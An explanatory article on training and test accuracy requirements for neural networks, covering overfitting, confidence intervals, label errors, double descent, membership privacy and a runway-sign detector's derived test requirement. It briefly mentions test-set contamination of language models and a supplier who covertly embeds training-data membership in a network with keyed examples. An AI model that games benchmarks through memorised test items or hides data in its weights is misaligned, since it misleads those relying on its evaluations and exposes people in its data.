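# Minimum Training and Test Accuracy as Requirements for Neural Networks

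## What training accuracy and test accuracy measure

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, into an answer using many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the network reproduces most of those answers. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples used for training. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that played no part in training the network or in choosing between versions of it. A developer, customer or regulator can set a minimum for each, and a network must then meet both before it goes into use.

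The simplest networks to score are classifiers, which pick one answer from a short list. A maintenance system might use vibration measurements to classify a bearing as "faulty" or "sound". Each example consists of a set of measurements and a label recording what an engineer found on opening the machine. An answer counts as correct if it matches the label.

### Three parts of one data set

Before training starts, developers divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test data. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), a thesis written at Aston University for the certification company Lloyd's Register, describes a separate use for each. Developers use the training data to adjust the weights. They usually train several networks, of different sizes or with different settings, and pick one by comparing them on the validation data. They then use the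 test data to check the chosen network.

A separate test set is useful even when data are expensive, because picking the best of many candidates is itself a way of fitting data, and the winner's score can owe a good deal to luck. Suppose 1,000 "classifiers" answer 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one of them gets 17 or more right is about 72%, but on fresh questions that winner will be right half the time on average. Real validation sets are larger and real candidates fewer, so the bias is usually much smaller, but the winner's validation accuracy still tends to be too high. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2019) give a small example of the procedure. As the fitted curves grow more complex, the training error keeps falling, while the validation error is lowest for a fifth-order polynomial. The developer calculates and reports the test error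 only after choosing a curve.

The size of each part is partly a matter of custom. Fischer (1997), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, the thesis that continued Paven's project, suggests using half the data for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. With very little data, developers can use cross-validation instead. They split the data into several pieces, train on all but one, and test on the piece left out. They repeat this until every piece has been used for testing, then average the errors.

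The contents of the test part matter more than its share of the data. No example may appear in two parts, and the test examples should cover the situations the network will meet in operation, in roughly the same proportions. A random split usually achieves this. For measurements taken over time, Paven prefers unbroken blocks, because neighbouring readings resemble each other. If two vibration readings taken a second apart are split between the training and test data, they are so nearly identical that the test partly measures how well the network has memorized its training data.

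### The definitions, and why the training score flatters

Suppose a network f answers k of n training examples correctly, and j of m test examples. Four quantities follow.

- Training accuracy: T = k / n.
- Test accuracy: S = j / m.
- Generalisation error: R = P(f(x) ≠ y), the probability of a wrong answer on a new input x with true label y, drawn from the conditions of use.
- Generalisation gap: G = R − (1 − T), the generalisation error minus the training error. The usual estimate is T − S.

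T and S come from counting, but R can't be observed because it covers every input that might ever arrive. 1 − S is a fair estimate of R only if the test examples come from the conditions of use. Sources use the terms for these quantities loosely. Course slides from the University of Toronto use "test error" to mean the expected error on a new input, and *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses "generalization gap" to mean the measured difference in performance between the two data sets.

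T tends to exceed S because the developer draws the training examples, chooses the weights to reduce the error on them, and only then draws the test examples, as Sarkar (2018) explains in *CS60010*, a university course on deep learning. The expected test error is therefore at least as large as the expected training error. For example, a program that stores every training example and its label scores 100% on the training data but has learned nothing that would help it with a bearing whose readings it has not stored. In a single trial, S can still exceed T, by luck or because the test examples happen to be easier.

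Paven illustrates the same effect with curves drawn through noisy points. A very flexible curve passes through every training point, so its training error is zero, but it swings wildly between them and misses the test points by a wide margin. A stiffer curve misses many training points slightly but does far better on the test points. With many more training points, though, the flexible curve does better than the stiff one, so a perfect training score alone does not show whether a network is good or bad. Longer training has a similar effect. The training error keeps falling, while the test error falls at first and then rises once the network starts to fit the noise. Fitting the training examples closely at the expense of new ones is called overfitting.

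### Reading the two scores together

The four networks below are invented, and for simplicity all of them attempt the same task.

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Estimated gap (points) | Errors per 1,000 test cases | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 1 | 210 | Too little capacity or too little training |
| 99% | 97% | 2 | 30 | Success, if 97% is enough for the task |
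| 99% | 75% | 24 | 250 | Overfitting, or a mismatch between the data sets |
| 94% | 93.5% | 0.5 | 65 | A small gap at a lower level of accuracy |

The 80/79 network does about as badly on its training examples as on new ones, so more data of the same kind would probably not help much. A larger network or longer training might help. Better inputs might also help if the current measurements do not contain the information that separates faulty bearings from sound ones. Wrong labels can also lower the score.

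If a network has 99% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy, the developers can look for the cause by scoring it on examples held back from the same source as the training data. If it gets about 75% on those too, it has overfitted. If it gets 97%, the test data differ in kind from the training data, perhaps because they come from another make of machine, and simplifying the network would be the wrong fix.

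The 94/93.5 network has the smallest gap but makes more than twice as many test errors as the 99/97 network. A rule that only capped the gap at one percentage point would accept the 94/93.5 and 80/79 networks and reject the best of the four. The gap is useful for diagnosis and for judging how far to trust the training score, but a requirement based on it also needs a minimum accuracy.

### How much a test score can vary

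A test score estimates a network's true accuracy from a sample of cases. Suppose a network gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right. The standard error is √(S(1 − S)/m), where S is the score and m is the number of test cases. Here it is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval of 93.6 to 96.4%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable when scores are near 100%, gives 93.5 to 96.2%. If developers repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

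A larger test set gives a narrower confidence interval. With 95 correct out of 100, the interval runs from 88.8% to 97.8%, and with 9,500 out of 10,000, it runs from 94.6% to 95.4%. Test set size also matters when comparing models. In *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, Varoquaux describes a public lung cancer classification contest, with at most 1,000 test cases, where the improvements were smaller than the noise.

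A requirement of "95% on the test data" is thus incomplete, because the 95% could apply to the score or to the lower end of the interval. A network with 950 correct answers out of 1,000 passes if it applies to the score, but would need 964 if it applies to the lower end. The interval is also valid only if the test cases are independent of one another and come from the conditions of use. It accounts for chance in the selection of test cases, but not for test data that don't represent those conditions.

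### When accuracy hides the errors that matter

Suppose the test data contain 10,000 bearings, 100 of them faulty. A program that always answers "sound" gets 9,900 right, so its accuracy is 99%, but it finds no faults. A network that finds 90 of the faulty bearings and raises a false alarm on 200 sound ones gets 9,790 right, so its accuracy is 97.9%. Only the network is worth installing, even though its accuracy is lower.

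For this reason, safety requirements often specify recall, the share of real cases that the network finds, or the false negative rate, the share that it misses. The program that always answers "sound" has a recall of zero, and the useful network has a recall of 90%. Recall has to be paired with another requirement, usually a limit on false alarms, because a program that always answered "faulty" would have a recall of 100%. Recall is also measured on fewer cases than the size of the test set suggests. The developers tested 10,000 bearings, but only 100 were faulty, and finding 90 of those gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82.6 to 94.5%.

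Rare cases also distort the comparison between training and test accuracy. Paven advises developers to train on roughly equal numbers from each class, because a network that sees few tumours among many healthy patients tends to classify everyone as healthy. The test data should keep the natural proportions. If the useful bearing network performs equally well on both data sets, with 90% recall on each, its accuracy is about 94% on training data that are half faulty and half sound, and 97.9% on the test data. The estimated gap of minus four points is due entirely to the different mix of cases.

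### When a score becomes a requirement

A measured score becomes a requirement when someone sets the minimum before seeing the result, names the data set and the metric, and attaches a consequence to failure. Paven's example specifications meet some of these conditions. One requires a network to recognise handwritten characters with an error probability of at most 1%, and another requires error bars within 1% of the predicted value above 100°C and within 5% elsewhere. If the network misses a limit, Paven wants the testers to finish the remaining tests anyway, identify which limits it missed, and send the project back to the appropriate stage, which may be data collection. Once developers have used a test result to rebuild the network, those test data have helped to choose between versions and are effectively validation data, so the next attempt needs fresh test data.

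Training requirements are less common. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) sums up the convention in machine-learning research as "Anything goes on the training set", with the test set alone deciding the ranking. Paven reports a theorem for two-class problems that gives a reason to set a training requirement. If a network errs on at most ε/2 of its training data, and has been trained on enough examples from the conditions of use, its generalisation error will very probably be at most ε. A permitted error of 2% would therefore call for at least 99% training accuracy. Paven warns that the number of examples needed is often impossibly large, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* finds generalisation bounds of limited practical use for deep networks.

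In the 1990s, practice lagged well behind such ideas. Paven tried a set of assessment guidelines on two projects, a detector of sleep disorders and a system for calibrating engine ignition, and neither had a quantitative target in its specification. Fischer approached the matter from safety engineering, where "safety integrity levels" represent ranges of the probability that a system fails when called upon. The strictest level allows fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. An ordinary test set is far too small to verify that rate. Even a network that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 test cases without an error.

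Engineers disagreed about how far tests could carry a safety argument at all. Paven thought that tests, together with checks on how the developers had worked, could make the assessment of a network at least as stringent as that of conventional software. The support for this was thin: two case studies, one of them still at an early stage. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, were more demanding. Their concern was the safety case, the reasoned justification, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Since engineers cannot read a network's function off its weights, they turn to test sets, which yield one overall error and no account of the hazards behind it. For critical uses Kurd and Kelly wanted arguments from analysis as well as from tests, and they proposed four criteria:

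- The network's mapping from inputs to outputs matches the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil answers that were valid before.
- It tolerates faulty inputs. This criterion is optional, depending on the application.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input.

None of the four demands includes an accuracy figure. The demand for a correct mapping is closest to a test requirement, but Kurd and Kelly held that studying outputs for chosen inputs would not be enough to show that the mapping is correct. The demand for repeatable behaviour resembles a training requirement that still applies after training ends.

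The paper proposes criteria but does not assess any actual network against them. It acknowledges that constraints strict enough for analysis, such as a ban on learning after deployment, may reduce performance. Kurd and Kelly (2007) later described a constrained network of this sort in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*. It is a hybrid whose behaviour engineers can express in meaningful terms and so argue about directly.

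## Networks that fit random labels: what a training requirement can show

Paven's theorem supports a training requirement only if the network has had enough training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how far large networks can be from meeting that condition. They trained image classifiers on random labels. On the smaller of their two image collections, the networks reached training accuracies above 99% but did no better than guessing on new images.

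### The experiment

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 of the pictures and tested on the other 10,000. They trained each type of network on the true labels and, separately, on a copy of the data in which every label was random. The random labels had no connection with the pictures, but they stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorise them. The researchers did not adjust the training settings for the random labels.

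Two of the designs, small versions of Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The others are multilayer perceptrons, which have no structure designed for images. Each network has between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, more than 20 for every training picture. The results below come from networks trained without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting).

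| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100.0% | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
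| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

(Batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers to steady training.) With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the networks in the last column had learned nothing that carried over to new pictures. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also reached zero training error when the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise.

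In the columns for true labels, all five networks have a training accuracy of 100.0%, but their test accuracies range from 50.51% to 85.75%. Even with true labels, a training requirement could not have distinguished between them.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed true and random labels, giving each picture a random label with some fixed probability. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased. At intermediate levels, then, a network memorised the wrong labels and still learned the pattern in the rest.

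Networks of this size clearly have enough capacity to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can assign any values to n examples, each described by d numbers. For 50,000 pictures of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest of the five networks. The proof establishes only that suitable weights exist, and it was surprising that ordinary training found them so easily.

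On ImageNet, a much larger collection with about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a bigger network called Inception V3 fit random labels a little less than perfectly. An answer counted as correct only if the network's first choice matched the label.

| Training of Inception V3 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, with regularisation | 92.18% | 77.84% |
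| True labels, without regularisation | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random labels, without regularisation | 95.20% | 0.11% |

A training requirement of 95% would have accepted the network with 0.11% test accuracy and rejected the one with 77.84%.

### What a training requirement is for

A network that meets a training requirement has enough capacity to reproduce its training labels, and the training procedure has found weights that do so. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, uses the random-label experiment to separate capacity and optimisation from generalisation, since training still worked when there was nothing to generalise. Zhang and colleagues later proposed discarding any supposed measure of generalisation that has the same value on natural and randomised data, a check that Wilson quotes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Training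 accuracy clearly fails this check, because a network can fit both kinds of data.

Failing the training requirement is more informative than meeting it. If a bearing classifier gets only 85% of its own training examples right, there is little reason to expect better on new ones, and the developers can look for the cause before they use any test data. If the inputs do not contain enough information to determine the answer, no amount of training will reach 99% without memorizing examples. The required accuracy therefore has to depend on the best accuracy those inputs allow.

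### Choosing the level

Two bearings can give identical vibration readings although one is faulty and the other sound. A program given only the readings must get one of them wrong. The lowest error rate any program could achieve from the given inputs is called the unavoidable error, or Bayes error. Developers usually cannot calculate it, but ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) describes a substitute. (ECSS is the body through which the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations develop common standards.) Developers measure the error of a group of experts, or of existing software, on the same task, treat it as an approximation to the lowest achievable error, and compare it with the network's error on the test data.

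Adding the training error to this comparison shows where the network falls short. The test error splits into three parts:

test error = unavoidable error + (training error − unavoidable error) + (test error − training error)

In an invented example, a panel of engineers who see only the vibration readings is wrong about 2% of the bearings, as checked by opening the machines. The network has a training error of 5% and a test error of 9%. The test error consists of 2 points that no one could remove, 3 points of training error that a better fit might remove, and the 4-point gap between training and test error.

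A training requirement limits the middle part. Developers who will accept one percentage point more error than the panel's would set the requirement at 97%, and this network, at 95%, would not meet it. If the panel had been wrong 4.5% of the time, the same two scores would split into 4.5 + 0.5 + 4. The requirement would then be 94.5%, the network would already meet it, and the developers would do better to work on the gap between training and test accuracy, perhaps by collecting more data. The test requirement depends instead on how many missed faults and false alarms the operator of the machines can tolerate. If the operator can tolerate fewer than the unavoidable error would produce, the project needs better sensors.

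Expert error is an imperfect estimate of the unavoidable error. Apart from sampling luck, it can only overestimate it, and ECSS notes that networks with enough good data can outperform people at some tasks, such as image recognition. If the bearing network had a training error of 0.5%, the middle part would be −1.5 points. Either the network had learned a pattern in the readings that the engineers missed, or it had memorised cases whose correct labels cannot be determined from the readings. A test error below 2% would favour the first explanation. The comparison also assumes that the experts had exactly the same information as the network. A panel that could also listen to the machine would set a standard that the network might be unable to reach.

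A universal figure is easier to apply but can rule out a useful network. ECSS gives a rule of thumb for the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. A score above 0.9 is very good, and developers should discard any network that scores below 0.8, although ECSS adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. The useful bearing network described earlier found 90 of 100 faults and raised 200 false alarms. Its precision is 31% and its F1 score is 0.46, so a developer following the rule would discard it. Whether that decision is sensible depends on how much it costs to inspect a sound bearing and to miss a faulty one.

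### Wrong labels

The split above assumes the labels are correct. If 300 of 10,000 training labels are wrong, a network that always gives the true answer has a training accuracy of 97%. A network with 100% training accuracy has reproduced all 300 mistakes. A requirement of 99% allows only 100 disagreements with the labels, so a network must reproduce at least 200 of the mistakes to meet it.

The harm from wrong labels depends on the kind of mistake. Random mistakes have no pattern, so the network has to memorise them one by one, and they may hardly affect its answers elsewhere. But if the engineers always recorded one type of wear as "sound", the network can learn that as a rule and apply it to new bearings with that wear. The test score will not reveal the problem if the same engineers labelled the test data.

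Wrong test labels also limit what a test score can show. With two classes and 3% of the test labels wrong, a network that scores 97% could have a true accuracy on those examples anywhere from 94% to 100%. Its true accuracy is 100% if it disagrees only with the wrong labels, and 94% if it matches every wrong label and makes mistakes on another 3% of the examples. A network that is always right would fail a test requirement of 99%, so the people who set such a requirement need to know that far fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

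Popular data sets often fall short of that. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined the test labels of ten data sets, or all the labels where there was no separate test set. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each one, or each one in a sample for the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. The error rate was 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 2.90% for a set of film reviews, 5.83% for ImageNet and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. The average across all ten was 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

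Some of these examples have no single right answer. Of the 2,916 faulty ImageNet labels, the workers agreed on one better label for 1,428. For the rest, they found that both the old and suggested labels applied, found that neither did, or could not agree. Correcting such a test set requires deciding what counts as correct, and some examples may need a list of correct labels.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 as a whole. But on the mislabelled examples, larger models predicted the original wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often. Most of the mistakes followed a pattern, and the larger models had learned it better. If the share of mislabelled examples in ImageNet increased by 6%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A developer whose data is noisier than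 ImageNet could therefore pick the worse network by relying on test accuracy measured with uncorrected labels.

### How a perfect fit can be harmless

The mixed-label experiment left unexplained why a network that has memorised thousands of wrong labels often still gives good answers on new pictures. Researchers call this benign overfitting. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes two worse outcomes: tempered overfitting, where fitting the noise clearly harms the predictions but leaves them roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, where the network fits the training data perfectly but its predictions are useless.

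As networks grow, their test error can fall, rise, and then fall again once they are larger than they need to be to fit all their training data. Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to this pattern, called double descent, in 2019, and Wilson traces earlier descriptions of it back to at least 1989. The older view, which *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) summarises, was that test error follows a U-shaped curve, in which small networks underfit, larger ones do better, and still larger ones overfit.

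The simplest example is a formula that predicts a value as a weighted sum of d inputs, with n training examples. When d is smaller than n, the formula generally cannot match every example. When d equals n, only one set of weights matches them all. Fitting the noise exactly can require very large weights, and the test error peaks here. When d is greater than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and standard training that starts from zero ends at the smallest of them, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Adding more inputs makes more sets of weights available, so the effect of the noise is spread more thinly and the test error can fall again. The formula at the peak and the much better ones beyond it would all meet a training requirement of 100%.

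Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks or especially mysterious. He fits data with a polynomial of order 150, far more flexible than most data need, and adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term:

loss = error on the training data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of the term of order j. If the points lie on a smooth curve, the polynomial fits them using mostly low-order terms and predicts new points well. If the points are pure noise, it uses its high-order terms to fit them too. The same model can therefore memorise noise and generalise from real structure, as the image classifiers did. Wilson calls the preference for simple solutions a "soft inductive bias", as opposed to a hard limit on what the model can express. He also shows that a Gaussian process, a statistical method with no layers or neurons, reproduces the mixed-label results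 on CIFAR-10.

These reproductions make a strong case that the behaviour is not unique to neural networks. It is harder to show that simplicity explains it. Zhang and colleagues had already tried using the overall size of the weights as a measure of simplicity, on a simple model of handwritten digits. A better way of preparing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, raise a more general objection. The classical theorems connect good generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the single trained model, and according to Sterkenburg and colleagues no theorem connects that with generalisation. Wilson offers bounds that depend on how far the trained model can be compressed, but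 they hold for any coding scheme fixed in advance, so it is still an assumption that real data suit the chosen scheme.

Nikolaou (2026) argues in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* that every learner that fits noisy labels perfectly has stored the same amount of noise, and that the important difference is how much of it affects predictions on new inputs. This argument does not rely on calling a model simple. Nikolaou measures the effect by how much the prediction for a given input would vary if one retrained on a fresh training set. If a rule copies the label of the most similar training example, its predictions vary a great deal, because one wrong label changes the answer for every input near it. A random forest averages many decision trees, so a single wrong label usually gets outvoted.

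Developers can estimate this variation by training on two separate halves of the data and comparing the predictions, which takes no extra labels. On 15 real data sets with noisy labels, the candidate that varied least fell short of the best available candidate's accuracy by 60% less than the one chosen with a held-out set. Nikolaou reports that the method fails when some candidates underfit, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer does not vary. A training requirement could help by removing such candidates first. The work is a preprint by a single author, though, and nobody can yet say in general which deep networks will overfit harmlessly. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) finds that a full theory of double descent in deep networks is still missing, and that the outcome depends on the number of examples and the strength of the signal relative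 to the noise.

### Should there be a limit on the gap?

A developer or regulator might want to add a third condition, that training accuracy exceed test accuracy by at most, say, three percentage points. As in the earlier example of the four invented networks, such a cap needs a minimum accuracy beside it, because an untrained network that guesses would otherwise pass. Stopping training early or choosing a smaller network can also shrink the gap by lowering training accuracy, whether or not the network does better on new cases.

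Combining the cap on the gap between training and test accuracy with a test requirement removes the worst of these results, but the cap then has the odd effect of rejecting acceptable networks only if they fit their training data very well. If the minimum test accuracy is 95% and the cap is three points, a network that passes the test requirement can exceed the cap only if its training accuracy is above 98%. A network with 100% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy fails, while one with 97% and 95% passes, even though the first makes 40 errors per 1,000 test cases and the second makes 50.

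Noisy labels make the problem worse, as Nikolaou showed with an artificial task. The label depends on one feature with eight possible values. Sixteen other features are irrelevant, and random flips make 15% of the labels wrong on average. The best possible rule therefore has an error of about 15% on both training and test data. Nikolaou trained five learners, none of them a neural network, on 4,096 examples, and all five reached a training error of 0.1%. The test errors below are the unavoidable 15% plus the excess that Nikolaou measured.

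| Learner | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table, with a majority vote for new inputs | 15.1% | 15.0 |
| Random forest | 15.5% | 15.4 |
| Gradient boosting | 21.4% | 21.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.5% | 27.4 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 28.1% | 28.0 |

A ten-point cap on the gap between training and test accuracy would reject all five, including two that are within half a point of the lowest possible error. When training accuracy is practically 100%, the gap is almost equal to the test error, so a cap only repeats the test requirement.

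The gap is more useful as a reason to investigate. If earlier versions of a network had gaps of about two points and the new one has nine, something has probably changed, and ECSS lists several faults to check for. The training data may come from a simulator and the test data from real sensors. The developers may have scaled the inputs differently in the two sets, for example by recalculating the minimum and maximum on the test data.

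An unusually small gap between training and test accuracy deserves as much attention as a large one. If information from the test data leaks into training, or a language model has memorised the test questions, the test score rises towards the training score, and the network would pass a cap on the gap. It makes more sense to write down an expected range for the gap before testing and to investigate any result outside it, without treating the range as a condition for acceptance.

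### What the gap reveals about the training data

The strongest argument for limiting the gap is privacy. If a hospital trains a network on patients with a particular disease, anyone who finds out that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) analysed how well an attacker could work out whether a record was in the training data. In their set-up, a coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a random example from the training data or from the general population. The attacker knows the example's true label, can run the network on it, and has to guess where it came from.

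One strategy is to guess "training data" whenever the network's answer is correct. For a real training example, the attacker makes that guess with probability T, the training accuracy. For an example from the population, the probability is 1 − R, where R is the generalisation error. The difference is T − (1 − R), which is exactly the generalisation gap G. Since the two origins are equally likely, the attacker is right with probability

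½T + ½R = (1 + G) / 2

The result holds on average over training sets, for any network design. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels, it implies that the attacker succeeds about 57% of the time against Inception, which has a gap of 14.25 points, and about 75% of the time against the perceptron with one hidden layer, which has a gap of 49.49 points. The rate is about 95% against Inception trained on random labels.

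The coin toss makes the attack look more dangerous than it often is. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were in Inception's training data, the attacker would flag all 100, along with about 8,490 others that the network also classified correctly. Only about 1% of the flags would be right. The attacker would learn more from wrong answers, because a network with 100% training accuracy never misclassifies a training example.

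A cap on the gap limits only this attack. Yeom and colleagues proved that a dishonest supplier can build a training procedure that hides membership information in a network while leaving the gap almost unchanged. For every training example, the procedure adds a few artificial ones generated with a secret key, and anyone with the key can later query the network on them. The researchers tried this with deep convolutional networks and recovered the membership information with very little loss of accuracy.

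Honest training can also leak information about the training data. In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) proved for a form of linear regression that membership attacks become more effective as the number of parameters grows beyond what a perfect fit needs. Double descent can lower the test error in the same range, so a larger model may be more accurate on new cases but less private. In the same setting, a standard kind of regularisation made the leak worse.

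Developers who need to protect the people in their data can put a requirement on the training procedure instead. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can change the outcome of training, and the parameter ε sets that limit. Yeom and colleagues showed that this caps the advantage of any membership attacker (twice the success rate, minus one) at e^ε − 1. With ε = 0.1, no attacker in the coin-toss set-up can be right more than about 55% of the time, whatever the training and test accuracies are.

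## A runway-sign detector: deriving the test requirement from an allowed failure rate

The test requirement for the bearing network depended on how many missed faults the operator could tolerate, a number the operator had to supply. In civil aviation, a safety assessment sets the allowed failure rate before anyone builds the system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a neural network's test requirement from such a rate, using the example of a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

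### From a hazard to an allowance

Safety assessors list the ways an aircraft function can fail, rate the severity of the effects, and set a maximum acceptable probability for each failure. A "minor" failure, which slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's work, is allowed to occur about once in 1,000 flight hours. A missing sign warning counts as minor because the system only backs up pilots, who already look for the signs. The system can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

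Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could lead to the hazard, and divide the acceptable probability among the components. Pai takes the figures from an earlier case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, which allowed the sign detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and encounters two signs, they halved this to 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

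Software is not usually given a failure probability. Aviation guidelines assign one to hardware, which breaks at random, but for software they require a certain rigour in development. A trained network is like software in that it always gives the same answer to the same image, but Pai argues that it still has a failure probability because the images it receives are a matter of chance. If it gets 3% of the camera's images wrong, its failure probability is 3%.

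Pai starts from the hazard and works down to the error. Kurd and Kelly found that test sets lacked this link between hazard and error. In Pai's view, the 2024 European guidance does not explain this step.

### Twelve images and six detections

For each image, the network outputs either a sign or no sign. A simple program then confirms a sign if at least six of 12 successive outputs are detections, in any order.

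The number 12 comes from the time available for detection. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), and the network has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot needs three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. The aircraft therefore covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, so 12 images works out to roughly ten per second.

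Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image. The system misses the sign altogether if at least seven of the 12 images are misses. If each image has the same miss probability and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.0000468. The other five terms add 0.0000034, so the total is about 5 missed signs in 100,000 approaches, which is a quarter of the allowance.

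| Per-image miss rate | Missed signs per 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.124 | 20 (the allowance) |
| 0.15 | 67 |
| 0.20 | 390 |

A network can therefore be wrong about one image in ten and still belong to a system that misses very few signs. But the system is sensitive to small changes in the network's miss rate. Raising that rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the number of signs the system misses by nearly 80.

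Designers can also change the confirmation threshold. Requiring seven detections instead of six would lower the highest acceptable miss rate to about 0.083, and requiring five would raise it to about 0.17. Pai reads a slightly higher range, 0.087 to 0.177, off a graph. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19, using a Poisson distribution, which only approximates the binomial. Under the binomial formula, that choice gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000 approaches, twice the allowance.

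### The requirements that follow

Pai writes down ten requirements, several of which restate another in mirror image. Without the duplicates, they are:

- The system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations.
- The program confirms a sign when at least six of 12 images are detections.
- The network's per-image miss rate is at most 0.1.
- The share of misses within a set of 12 images is at most 0.187.
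- The network's generalisation error is at most 0.124.
- Its false negative rate on the test data is at most 0.1, so its recall is at least 0.9.

Pai considers only scenes that contain a sign, so every wrong answer is a miss, and the generalisation error and the test false negative rate both measure misses. The generalisation error is the true per-image miss rate, and the allowance is used up when it reaches 0.124. Limiting the test rate to 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.024 in case the test underestimates the true rate.

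This removes the ambiguity in a requirement such as "95% on the test data". The 0.1 applies to the measured score and the 0.124 to the true rate, and the test set must contain enough images for the measured score to support a conclusion about the true rate.

The limit of 0.187 is harder to defend. Pai obtains it by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses, 1.2 + 1.04 = 2.24, and dividing by 12. If engineers applied it to every approach, three misses would exceed the limit, even though nine detections are more than enough to confirm a sign. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would have three or more misses in about 11% of approaches.

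None of the ten is a training requirement. A network that finds 91% of the signs in the test images passes whether it finds 99% or 91% of those in its training images. Pai uses the training error only to define the generalisation gap.

### How many test images

To connect the test result with the true rate, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent observations strays far from its expected value. For a true miss rate R, a measured rate E on η independent test images, and a tolerance ε:

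P(|R − E| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

Pai sets the right-hand side to 0.001 and the tolerance to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, as a safety margin. Solving for η gives

η ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images.

Each of these images must contain a sign. If the network misses the sign in 10% of them, its true miss rate is at most 0.112, with 99.9% confidence. At that rate, the binomial formula gives about 1 missed sign in 10,000 approaches, half the allowance.

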